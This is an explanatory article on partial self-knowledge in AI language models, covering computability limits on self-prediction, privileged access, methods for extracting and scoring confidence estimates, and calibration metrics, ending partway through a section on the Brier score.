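# Partial self-knowledge in AI systems: self-monitoring, confidence calibration and self-report

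## What an AI system can know about itself, and why partial knowledge is enough

A self-assessment is any statement or signal that an AI system produces about its own answers, behaviour or internal state. A chatbot produces one when it adds "about 70% sure" to an answer, and so does a software agent when it stops halfway through a job to ask for help because its last three attempts failed. Psychologists call the human capacity for self-assessment metacognition, and since 2023 researchers have applied the word loosely to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, found no clear definition of the word, which often means only that a model revises its own draft.

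People who build or judge an AI system need to know whether its self-assessments agree with the ground truth, the independently established facts used to check them. Even imperfect agreement can be useful. Suppose a coding assistant's patches work nine times in ten when it reports high confidence and four times in ten when it reports low confidence. A team can save a good deal of work by sending only the low-confidence patches to a reviewer, even if the assistant cannot explain any of its failures.

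### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature makes it pick improbable tokens more often.

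The model turns incoming text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers these layers compute for a particular text are the model's activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example dialogues and human ratings, as Zakharova outlines in *Missing the Subject*. This post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant and shapes how it writes about itself. The assistant may write "I'm not certain" because raters liked modest answers, regardless of what its activations were at the time.

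When a user asks the model about itself, it can draw on the text in its context window, including everything it has already written there. It can also draw on what its weights store from training, which included many documents about language models in general. Finally, it can use its activations for the current token and, through a mechanism called attention, those from earlier in the conversation.

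Other facts never reach the model. Its output layer produces token probabilities, but only the chosen token is fed back as input. The software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the model receives its value only if someone writes it into the prompt. The model uses its weights at every step, but the standard design gives it no way to read them as data.

A model can use its activations without describing them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains the difference by comparing two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A model that labels a film review "positive" computes the label from its activations, but the label describes the review, not the model. Researchers disagree about whether current models do anything closer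 to what a reflective program does.

### Five kinds of self-assessment

A user might ask a coding assistant to fix a bug in a payments program. The assistant reads and edits files and runs commands, perhaps for an hour. It could report on itself in five ways.

| Question | What the assistant might report | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | "This function computes the tax correctly, 85% sure." | Tests, or a reviewer with the correct figures |
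| Is this task succeeding? | "Two of four failing tests now pass, and I expect to finish." | The state of the program when the work ends |
| What would I do? | "If the tests needed a password, I would stop and ask." | Its behaviour when it really meets that situation |
| What did I do, and why? | "I deleted the cache because it was corrupt." | Logs for the action, controlled re-runs for the reason |
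| What is my internal state? | "I was thinking about rounding errors." | Measurements of the model's internals, or deliberate changes to them |

The ground truth gets harder to establish further down the table. A tax calculation is right or wrong, and a test can check it in seconds. Success on a whole task has to be defined first, because all four tests might pass while the customer's bug remains. The ground truth for a self-prediction, a forecast of how the model would behave in a described situation, is usually a frequency, because the software picks tokens partly at random. For example, the assistant may stop and ask in 17 runs out of 20.

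When an AI assistant says it deleted a cache because the cache was corrupt, it is explaining both what it did and why. An engineer can check the log to see whether it deleted the cache. To test the reason, the engineer has to restore the program to its earlier state, replace the corrupt cache with a healthy one, and run the task again. If the assistant deletes the healthy cache too, corruption was probably not the cause.

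To check a model's reports about its internal states, researchers need a case where they can measure the state directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one small feature, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and computed which one a model assigns the higher probability. Then they asked the same model which sentence was better. Across 21 models, both methods usually favored the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Another approach is concept injection, in which researchers add a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations, so they know what is there, and test whether the model can detect it.

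### Why complete self-knowledge is out of reach

It would be natural to guess that a program cannot know itself because it cannot see its own code. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot do, rules this explanation out. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, includes a two-line Python program that prints its own source code:

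```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, and the second line fills the gap with the template. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now called Kleene's recursion theorem, in 1938. For any program that takes a piece of code and an input, there is another program that does the same job with its own code filled in. *Automata, Computability, and Complexity* (Lynch, 2010), an MIT lecture course, gives the example of a program that measures the length of its input. It obtains its own code, runs that code on the input minus the first symbol, and adds one.

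A program can hold a full copy of itself and compute with it, but it still cannot always work out what it will do. The proof is a short diagonal argument.

1. Suppose a perfect predictor exists. Given any program's code and an input, it always finishes, and it correctly outputs whether that program will answer "yes".
2. Build an assistant that holds its own code, as Kleene's theorem allows, and that runs the predictor on itself and the current input.
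3. Give the assistant one rule: do the opposite of the prediction.
4. If the prediction is "yes", the assistant answers "no". If the prediction is anything else, the assistant answers "yes".
5. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so the perfect predictor cannot exist.

Nothing here depends on hidden information or limited computing power. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* recounts a similar point that Kurt Gödel made about people. He said that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to negate it. He concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will learn it.

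If an assistant tried to predict its output by running an exact copy of itself, it would never finish, because the copy would also have to run a copy, and so on. Another of Lynch's programs shows the problem. It runs itself on its input and adds one to the result. If the output were 5, it would also have to be 6. This contradiction never arises because each run starts another, so the program never produces an output.

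Henry Gordon Rice extended the negative result from single answers to behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can take the code of an arbitrary program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is never deleting a file that the user did not name. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the supposed procedure on its own code. If the verdict is that it has the property, it imitates a program that lacks it, and if the verdict is that it lacks the property, it imitates one that has it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Facts about a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, remain decidable.

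How far this applies to AI is less settled. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a standard of alignment. They recommend architectures that guarantee the model halts. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes the general use of the theorem for traits such as being moral or contained.

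The word "arbitrary" matters here because a deployed language model is one particular program, with a maximum length for its input and output. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that if a program must stop within a fixed number of steps and use a fixed number of states, one can in principle decide questions about its behaviour by checking every case. In practice this is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. For a real model, then, the obstacle to a complete account of its behaviour is mostly the amount of computation required.

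The diagonal argument still works when computing time is limited. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives every decision-making program a limit of T steps and counts a failure to answer in time as "no". Suppose a general method could find any such program's decision within T steps. A program could then use the method to look up its own decision and output the opposite, still within T steps, which would make the method's answer wrong. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Particular decisions can still be predicted faster. If the operating system blocks the coding assistant from deleting files, the assistant can predict with very little computation that it will delete none.

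All of these results rule out a general method that is always right and always finishes. Lloyd notes that better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate of a predictor that may sometimes be wrong, and that "I don't know" is an honest answer to the cases it cannot settle. The results still allow self-knowledge that is narrow (will this patch pass this test?), approximate (the job will take roughly two hours) or statistical (patches of this sort pass 80% of the time), which covers almost everything an engineer wants from a self-assessment.

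No one builds coding assistants to contradict their own forecasts, but a milder version of the problem could arise by accident. When an assistant writes "this will probably fail", that sentence becomes part of its input, and it may then work more carefully and succeed. A tester can avoid this by collecting the forecast in a separate run and keeping it out of the run that does the task.

### Four routes to a correct self-assessment

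Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether it can repair a program in COBOL, an old business programming language. The assistant answers "probably not" and turns out to be right. It could have reached that answer in four ways.

A model that predicts its own errors may be relying on cues in the question, such as an old language or a long file, which tend to be hard for any model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, show that such cues can raise a predictor's score on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. If a model is weak in history, a predictor can score well by marking every history question as a likely error, without any information about which historical facts the model has learned. Question format helps too, since a guess at a two-option question is right half the time. To isolate the model's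 own contribution, Seo and colleagues estimate the accuracy available from the question alone and subtract it from the total. They found that existing methods rely heavily on cues in the question, and that methods that do so work poorly on new kinds of question.

The assistant may instead have used stored facts about itself. Training documents might describe language models as poor at COBOL, or the developer might have listed weaknesses in the prompt. Fine-tuning can also store such facts. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give particular weights to different features when making a choice, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues observe that these reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the choice as it happens. Stored facts also go out of date, so a description of last year's model may be false of this year's.

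Third, the assistant may have attempted the task and observed the result, for example by trying a repair, running the tests and reading the errors. This is often the most dependable method, but it usually uses the most resources, and it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo.

Finally, the assistant may have read an internal signal, some feature of its activations that differs between cases where it has the necessary knowledge and cases where it does not. People usually mean this when they speak of a machine knowing itself. It is the hardest route to demonstrate, because the same report could have come from any of the other three. The source matters to an engineer because each route fails under different conditions. Cues fail when the mix of questions changes, stored facts fail when the model changes, and observation fails when there is nothing yet to observe.

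### Privileged access

A system has privileged access when it can use information about itself that an equally equipped outsider cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces the idea with the example of hunger. You feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do.

For software, "equally equipped" needs a careful definition, because an outsider with a copy of the weights could recompute every activation. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore say that a system introspects when it obtains information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of an experimenter taking a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever,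 anyone else in the room could have made the same report.

In their experiment on the other sort of temperature, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when it asked for a factual one they answered "low", largely regardless of the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. Their reports followed the style of the text, roughly as one would expect, since the setting never enters the calculation.

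The evidence is more mixed for the correctness of answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's activations could often be used to predict another's correctness. Where two models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This is decent evidence that a model's activations hold some private information about the correctness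 of recalled facts. It doesn't show that the model can put that information into words, because the researchers used a probe to extract it.

A model's self-report can be useful even without privileged access to its own states. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict which of their own and each other's exam answers were right, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a Llama model that had learned to predict whether a user's hints or doubts would sway its answers was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time on the same task. Llama's forecasts were informative even though another model could match them. A warning that helps catch bad patches is just as useful whether it came from a private signal or an ordinary cue. The sensible comparison is then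 with an outside checker, which is the better choice where it is more accurate or easier to run. Privileged access becomes important when no practical outside check exists, as may be true of some reports about internal states.

### Monitoring and control

A correct self-assessment has no effect until something acts on it. The standard account of this point comes from 1990 work on human memory by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. They distinguished an object level, which does the task, from a meta level, which keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control runs the other way. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the example of a student who exercises control by spending more time on difficult material. Control doesn't by itself produce feedback about its effects, so a coding assistant that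 switches to a new strategy has to monitor again to find out whether it works.

Monitoring and control can occur separately, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) builds a benchmark around the ways they do. An assistant that reports 30% confidence in a patch and merges it anyway is monitoring without control. Rerunning the full test suite after every edit is control without monitoring, because the assistant makes no judgement about which edits are doubtful, though the policy may be sensible. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) examines, for each finding, exactly what the system monitors, how researchers know this, and whether the result guides later steps.

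Language models often fail at the last of these. In the studies that Liu and colleagues survey, models predict their own success better than chance, but these predictions generally do not lead them to change strategy reliably. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) addresses this by moving part of the control outside the model. Before each attempt, the system asks the model how likely it is to know the answer, and a separately learned rule uses the model's self-assessments to direct the attempts. For a coding assistant, the rule could be a few lines of code that block a merge whenever the model's confidence falls below 0.7. Such a rule works even if the model never acts on its own doubts, as long as its stated confidence helps to predict which patches will fail.

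## Getting a confidence estimate from a model

Methods for getting a confidence score need different levels of access to the model. Some commercial services return only text, while others also return token probabilities. Only someone who runs the model on their own machines can read its activations. The methods below start with those that need only text. An example with invented numbers shows how four of the methods can disagree. It uses the question "Which city was the capital of Brazil just before Brasília?", whose correct answer is Rio de Janeiro.

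### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence, either in the same call as the answer or in a second call that shows the model its own answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second call. The prompt repeats the question and the model's full response, then asks how confident the model is that the response is correct, as a number from 0 to 100 in a fixed format. A script extracts the number and divides it by 100. For example, if the model answers "Rio de Janeiro" and states 95%, the script produces a confidence of 0.95.

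Models asked to state their confidence often give nearly every answer the same high number. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked GPT-4o 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. The model's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but it was right 76.2% of the time. Its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one) of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.81 on the same questions, so the usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the model.

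A model's confidence estimate also depends on the format of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. If the three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 between numbers and labels and −0.07 between numbers and choices. Even when a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it chose to pass 27% of the time. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

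Asking the model for several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with confidences that add up to 1, can improve the estimate without further calls. In Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77, possibly because it makes the model compare alternatives.

It is unclear whether a model's hedging words indicate its confidence better than the numbers it states. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, had a second model judge the hedging ("probably", "might") in exam answers from 80 models. Its ratings did better than both stated numbers and token probabilities. Wang and Zhang used a fixed list to convert hedging phrases to numbers and found this the weakest of the four kinds of stated confidence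 they tried. The results may differ because a judge that reads each phrase in context does better than a list. But Tao and colleagues also found that their judge gave low confidence to replies that ignored the instructions, which small models often did on questions they got wrong. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from detecting malformed replies.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

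Output consistency requires no more access to the model than stated confidence, but it takes more calls. The engineer sends the same question several times in separate conversations, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary. The most common answer becomes the final one, and its share of the samples is the confidence estimate. Studies typically use 5 to 15 samples per question.

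Suppose ten samples of the Brazil question come back like this:

- "Rio de Janeiro" three times, "Rio" twice, and "Rio de Janeiro, until 1960" once
- "Salvador" three times
- "São Paulo" once

A script that compares exact strings reports a tie between "Rio de Janeiro" and "Salvador" at 0.3 because it counts other wordings of Rio as separate answers. A person reading the answers would count them together and give Rio 0.6.

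Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning to deal with this. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues, and a later version to Farquhar and colleagues. The variant in *HalluScan* (2026) needs only text and works as follows.

1. Sample K answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A smaller language model trained to judge entailment makes this decision.
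3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p<sub>k</sub> = |C<sub>k</sub>| / K, where |C<sub>k</sub>| is the number of answers in group k.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>.

The entropy is zero when all K answers share one meaning and reaches its maximum, log K, when they all differ in meaning. For the Brazil question, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives H = 0.90 with natural logarithms. Voss converts entropy to confidence with the formula 1 − H / log K, which gives 1 − 0.90 / 2.30 = 0.61. Entropy over the exact strings would be 1.50, which gives a confidence of 0.35.

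The grouping adds computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of meaning comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers can require comparing 45 pairs. The grouping can also go wrong when an answer adds a correct detail. "Rio de Janeiro, until 1960" entails "Rio de Janeiro", but the reverse is false because the longer answer includes a date. A strict judge would put the longer answer in its own group and raise the entropy to 1.17.

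Varying the input is an alternative to random sampling. For questions about tables, Voss sent each table in four file formats at temperature zero and measured how often the answers agreed. This took four calls instead of five and worked nearly as well as sampling for most of the models. Few other kinds of input can be reformatted this completely while keeping the same content.

### Token probability

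If the service returns token probabilities, the engineer can calculate a score from the original answer with no further calls. The usual formula, which Tao and colleagues give, averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and undoes the logarithm:

confidence = exp( (1/n) Σ log p<sub>i</sub> )

Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from scoring low simply because they contain more tokens. For example, if "Rio" has probability 0.62, "de" 0.68 and "Janeiro" 0.99, their product is 0.42 and their geometric mean is 0.75.

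Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce one wording, so it reflects uncertainty about the phrasing as well as the fact, and neither number is quite the probability that the answer is right. The 0.68 for "de" is low because the model sometimes stops after "Rio", which would be equally correct.

The relationship between an answer's token probability and its accuracy can even reverse when a model reasons first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. The final answer largely copies the conclusion already in the written reasoning, which might explain a weak relationship but not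 a reversed one. A team that sets a threshold for accepting answers in one mode and then switches to the other could accept the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Asking whether the answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later work still uses, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the token probability of option A, so the second call generates only one token. For example, if the proposed answer is "Rio de Janeiro" and the model gives option A a probability of 0.82, its confidence in that answer is 0.82.

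When a model is asked a true-or-false question, it may divide its probability between "True", "TRUE" and a version with a space in front. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds the probabilities of these variants together. Where token probabilities are unavailable, *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) asks the question repeatedly and uses the share of "true" replies, which requires more calls.

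In the original experiments, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved its calibration, and so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them. The samples helped much more with short answers than with code or long mathematical solutions. On a harder set of table questions, Voss measured an AUROC of 0.42 for P(True) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning the model's wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones.

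### Probes on activations

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the two together to predict the share of correct answers. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data.

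A probe estimates a model's confidence from its internal activations, without changing its weights. An engineer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer and one token position, and trains a simple classifier to predict which of the model's answers were right. For a new question, the classifier uses the activations from the same layer and position. *No Answer Needed* (2025) notes that this takes a single pass through the model and a little arithmetic, whereas sampling would typically require generating 10 to 20 answers. Most of the effort goes into collecting the labelled questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* avoids the need for reference answers by training its probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

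Probes often fail on questions unlike those in their training set. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that performance dropped substantially even between similar question-answering datasets. One cause is that probes rely on cues in the question, a reliance that Seo and colleagues measured. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a probe on the earliest layers with a useful signal did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

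A probe's performance also depends on the layer it reads. For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports probe AUROCs from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.84 at a middle layer, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.70 for a score based on token probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) instead found that simple output-based scores beat probes in every tested model above 410 million parameters. Even with access to activations, it makes sense to try the simpler scores first and check whether a probe improves on them.

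### When the same wrong answer comes back ten times

Now suppose the user asks which city was Brazil's first capital. The right answer is Salvador, but the model answers "Rio de Janeiro" in all ten samples. These are the invented scores for both questions:

| Method | Capital just before Brasília (answer: Rio, right) | First capital (answer: Rio, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |
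| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| P(True) | 0.82 | 0.58 |

If the system uses semantic entropy and releases only answers that score above 0.7, it blocks the right answer and releases the wrong one, which has the highest possible score. More samples would not help, because the model would keep making the same error. Only P(True) catches the error in this example, and there is no guarantee that it would in practice.

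In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied real errors of this kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary. P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent errors. Probes did best, at 0.75 to 0.86 when trained on questions from the same dataset.

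Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. With Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Reasoning also made the models right more often, but sampling was less able to expose the errors that remained.

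A second model can help detect errors because models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and combined a probe on that model's activations with the probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test.

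### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang tested four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) with 24 methods that need only text. Voss compared P(True) with other methods on a difficult set of questions about tables. The table gives AUROCs from both studies. The first column is averaged over the four models and three sets of open-ended questions.

| Method | Trivia and reading questions, four models | Table questions, Llama-3.3-70B |
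|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five replies | 0.81 | not tested |
| P(True) | not tested | 0.62 |
| Output consistency | not tested | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The second column makes sampling look slightly better than it is, because a majority vote also changes the answer being assessed. Llama's accuracy was 33% with one reply and 43% with the majority answer. Still, sampling beat P(True) on all three models that Voss tested with both methods. A team that already pays for five samples can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number in each one, for almost no extra money.

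Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, a probe and output consistency on the same 842 questions. Consistency was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring about twice as high as stated confidence on their measure, with the probe in between. Consistency's advantage may shrink on very hard questions. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found weak correlations with correctness for gpt-4.1-mini: 0.31 for consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, those differences could easily be chance.

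### What stated confidence reflects inside the model

A model may make up a confidence rating only because it was asked for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon after which the model wrote its rating. Since the model can use only earlier text at each token, any assessment present at the line break must have formed before the model processed the request for a rating.

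In the patching experiment, the researchers first removed the information about the answer by replacing the answer's tokens at the input with an average from 100 other trials. The confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. The researchers then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring the token just after the line break had no effect.

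The noising experiment left the answer intact and overwrote the activations at a single position with an average over high- and low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings when done at the line break or the colon, but had no effect at the token after the line break. Moving line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

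Attention blocking traced the route between the positions. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, the same as in a control test. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The model thus seems to form its assessment as it processes the answer, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when writing a rating. This is probably the main route but not the only one, since each intervention had only a partial effect and, in the original longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had none, perhaps because the many tokens in between also carried the information.

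The model's stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability alone. The result also doesn't show privileged access, because the researchers pasted the earlier answer into a new prompt, and the model would compute the same activations for the same text if somebody else had written it.

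### What to record about the procedure

Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better confidence estimate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. They tested five open models on four datasets (20 settings), keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They then changed the text before the answer and recalculated its token probability.

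In the "bare" version, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In the other main version, it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average token score was 0.15 in the bare version and 0.73 in the other, though the answers were identical. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore give very different results in the two versions.

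The ranking of the answers changed as well. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 in the bare version to 0.76 under the original prompt, overtaking stated confidence, which stayed at 0.70. Across the 20 settings, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC gap between the two methods by 0.189 on average, more than the gap of 0.145 in the bare version. For calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, the shift was 0.287 and the gap in the bare version was 0.304. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" had little effect.

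Stated confidence was also sensitive to how an answer was spelled. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models rated the reference answer only 0.056 higher on average than a plausible wrong one. Replacing one accepted spelling of a right answer with the dataset's preferred form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. The models in the main tests had 7 to 9 billion parameters, though the shift in token scores also appeared in models with up to 72 billion.

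A confidence score is therefore hard to interpret or reuse without a record of how someone obtained it. Kim and Kang end with a reporting checklist for comparisons of stated confidence and token probability. Extended to the other methods, the record should include:

- **The model and its mode.** This means the exact version, and whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering.
- **The prompts.** Record the full prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer, and the full text that came before the answer when the score was read. For a system that checks its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading token probability under the prompt that produced them.
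- **The answer under assessment.** Give its exact wording and its origin, such as a single reply, a majority vote or another model.
- **The calculation.** For sampling, this covers the number of samples, the temperature and the grouping rule. For token probability, it is the way of combining tokens, and for P(True), the spellings that count as "true". A probe needs its layer, token position and training data.
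- **The rule for marking answers correct.** In the bare version, a switch from lenient to exact matching moved the gap in calibration error by 0.181.
- **Replies without a usable score.** In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a script could extract stated confidence for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. An average over those three would look like a result for all fifty.

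## Scoring confidence against the facts

To score a model's confidence, an engineer marks each answer right or wrong and compares the marks with the confidence scores. The comparison can test calibration (whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) or discrimination (whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones). Two invented models show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Each answers 100 questions and gets 68 right.

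- Model A gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of them are right.
- Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.68.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal. Model A has points at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), both below the diagonal, so it is overconfident at both levels. Model B has one point, at (0.68, 0.68), which is on the diagonal.

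Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc<sub>m</sub> is the bin's share of right answers and conf<sub>m</sub> is its average confidence. Model A's ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, and Model B's is 0. ECE therefore ranks Model B first, although Model B's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Any model can get an ECE of zero in the same way, by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

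ECE also gives a gap the same weight wherever it occurs. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 matters much more at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.55. At 0.95 it means twice as many errors as the confidence implies (10% instead of 5%), but at 0.55 only about a ninth more (50% instead of 45%). They propose the calibrated size ratio, which adds up 1 / (1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of answers, N. A calibrated model scores about 1. Model B scores exactly 1, while Model A scores (12 / 0.1 + 20 / 0.4) / 100 = 1.7, the total expected from a calibrated model that had answered 170 questions instead of 100. The ratio can be very high when ECE is tiny, because a single wrong answer at a confidence near 1 adds a very large term to the ratio but at most 1/N to ECE.

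### Scores that reward stating the real probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c<sub>i</sub> and the result o<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:
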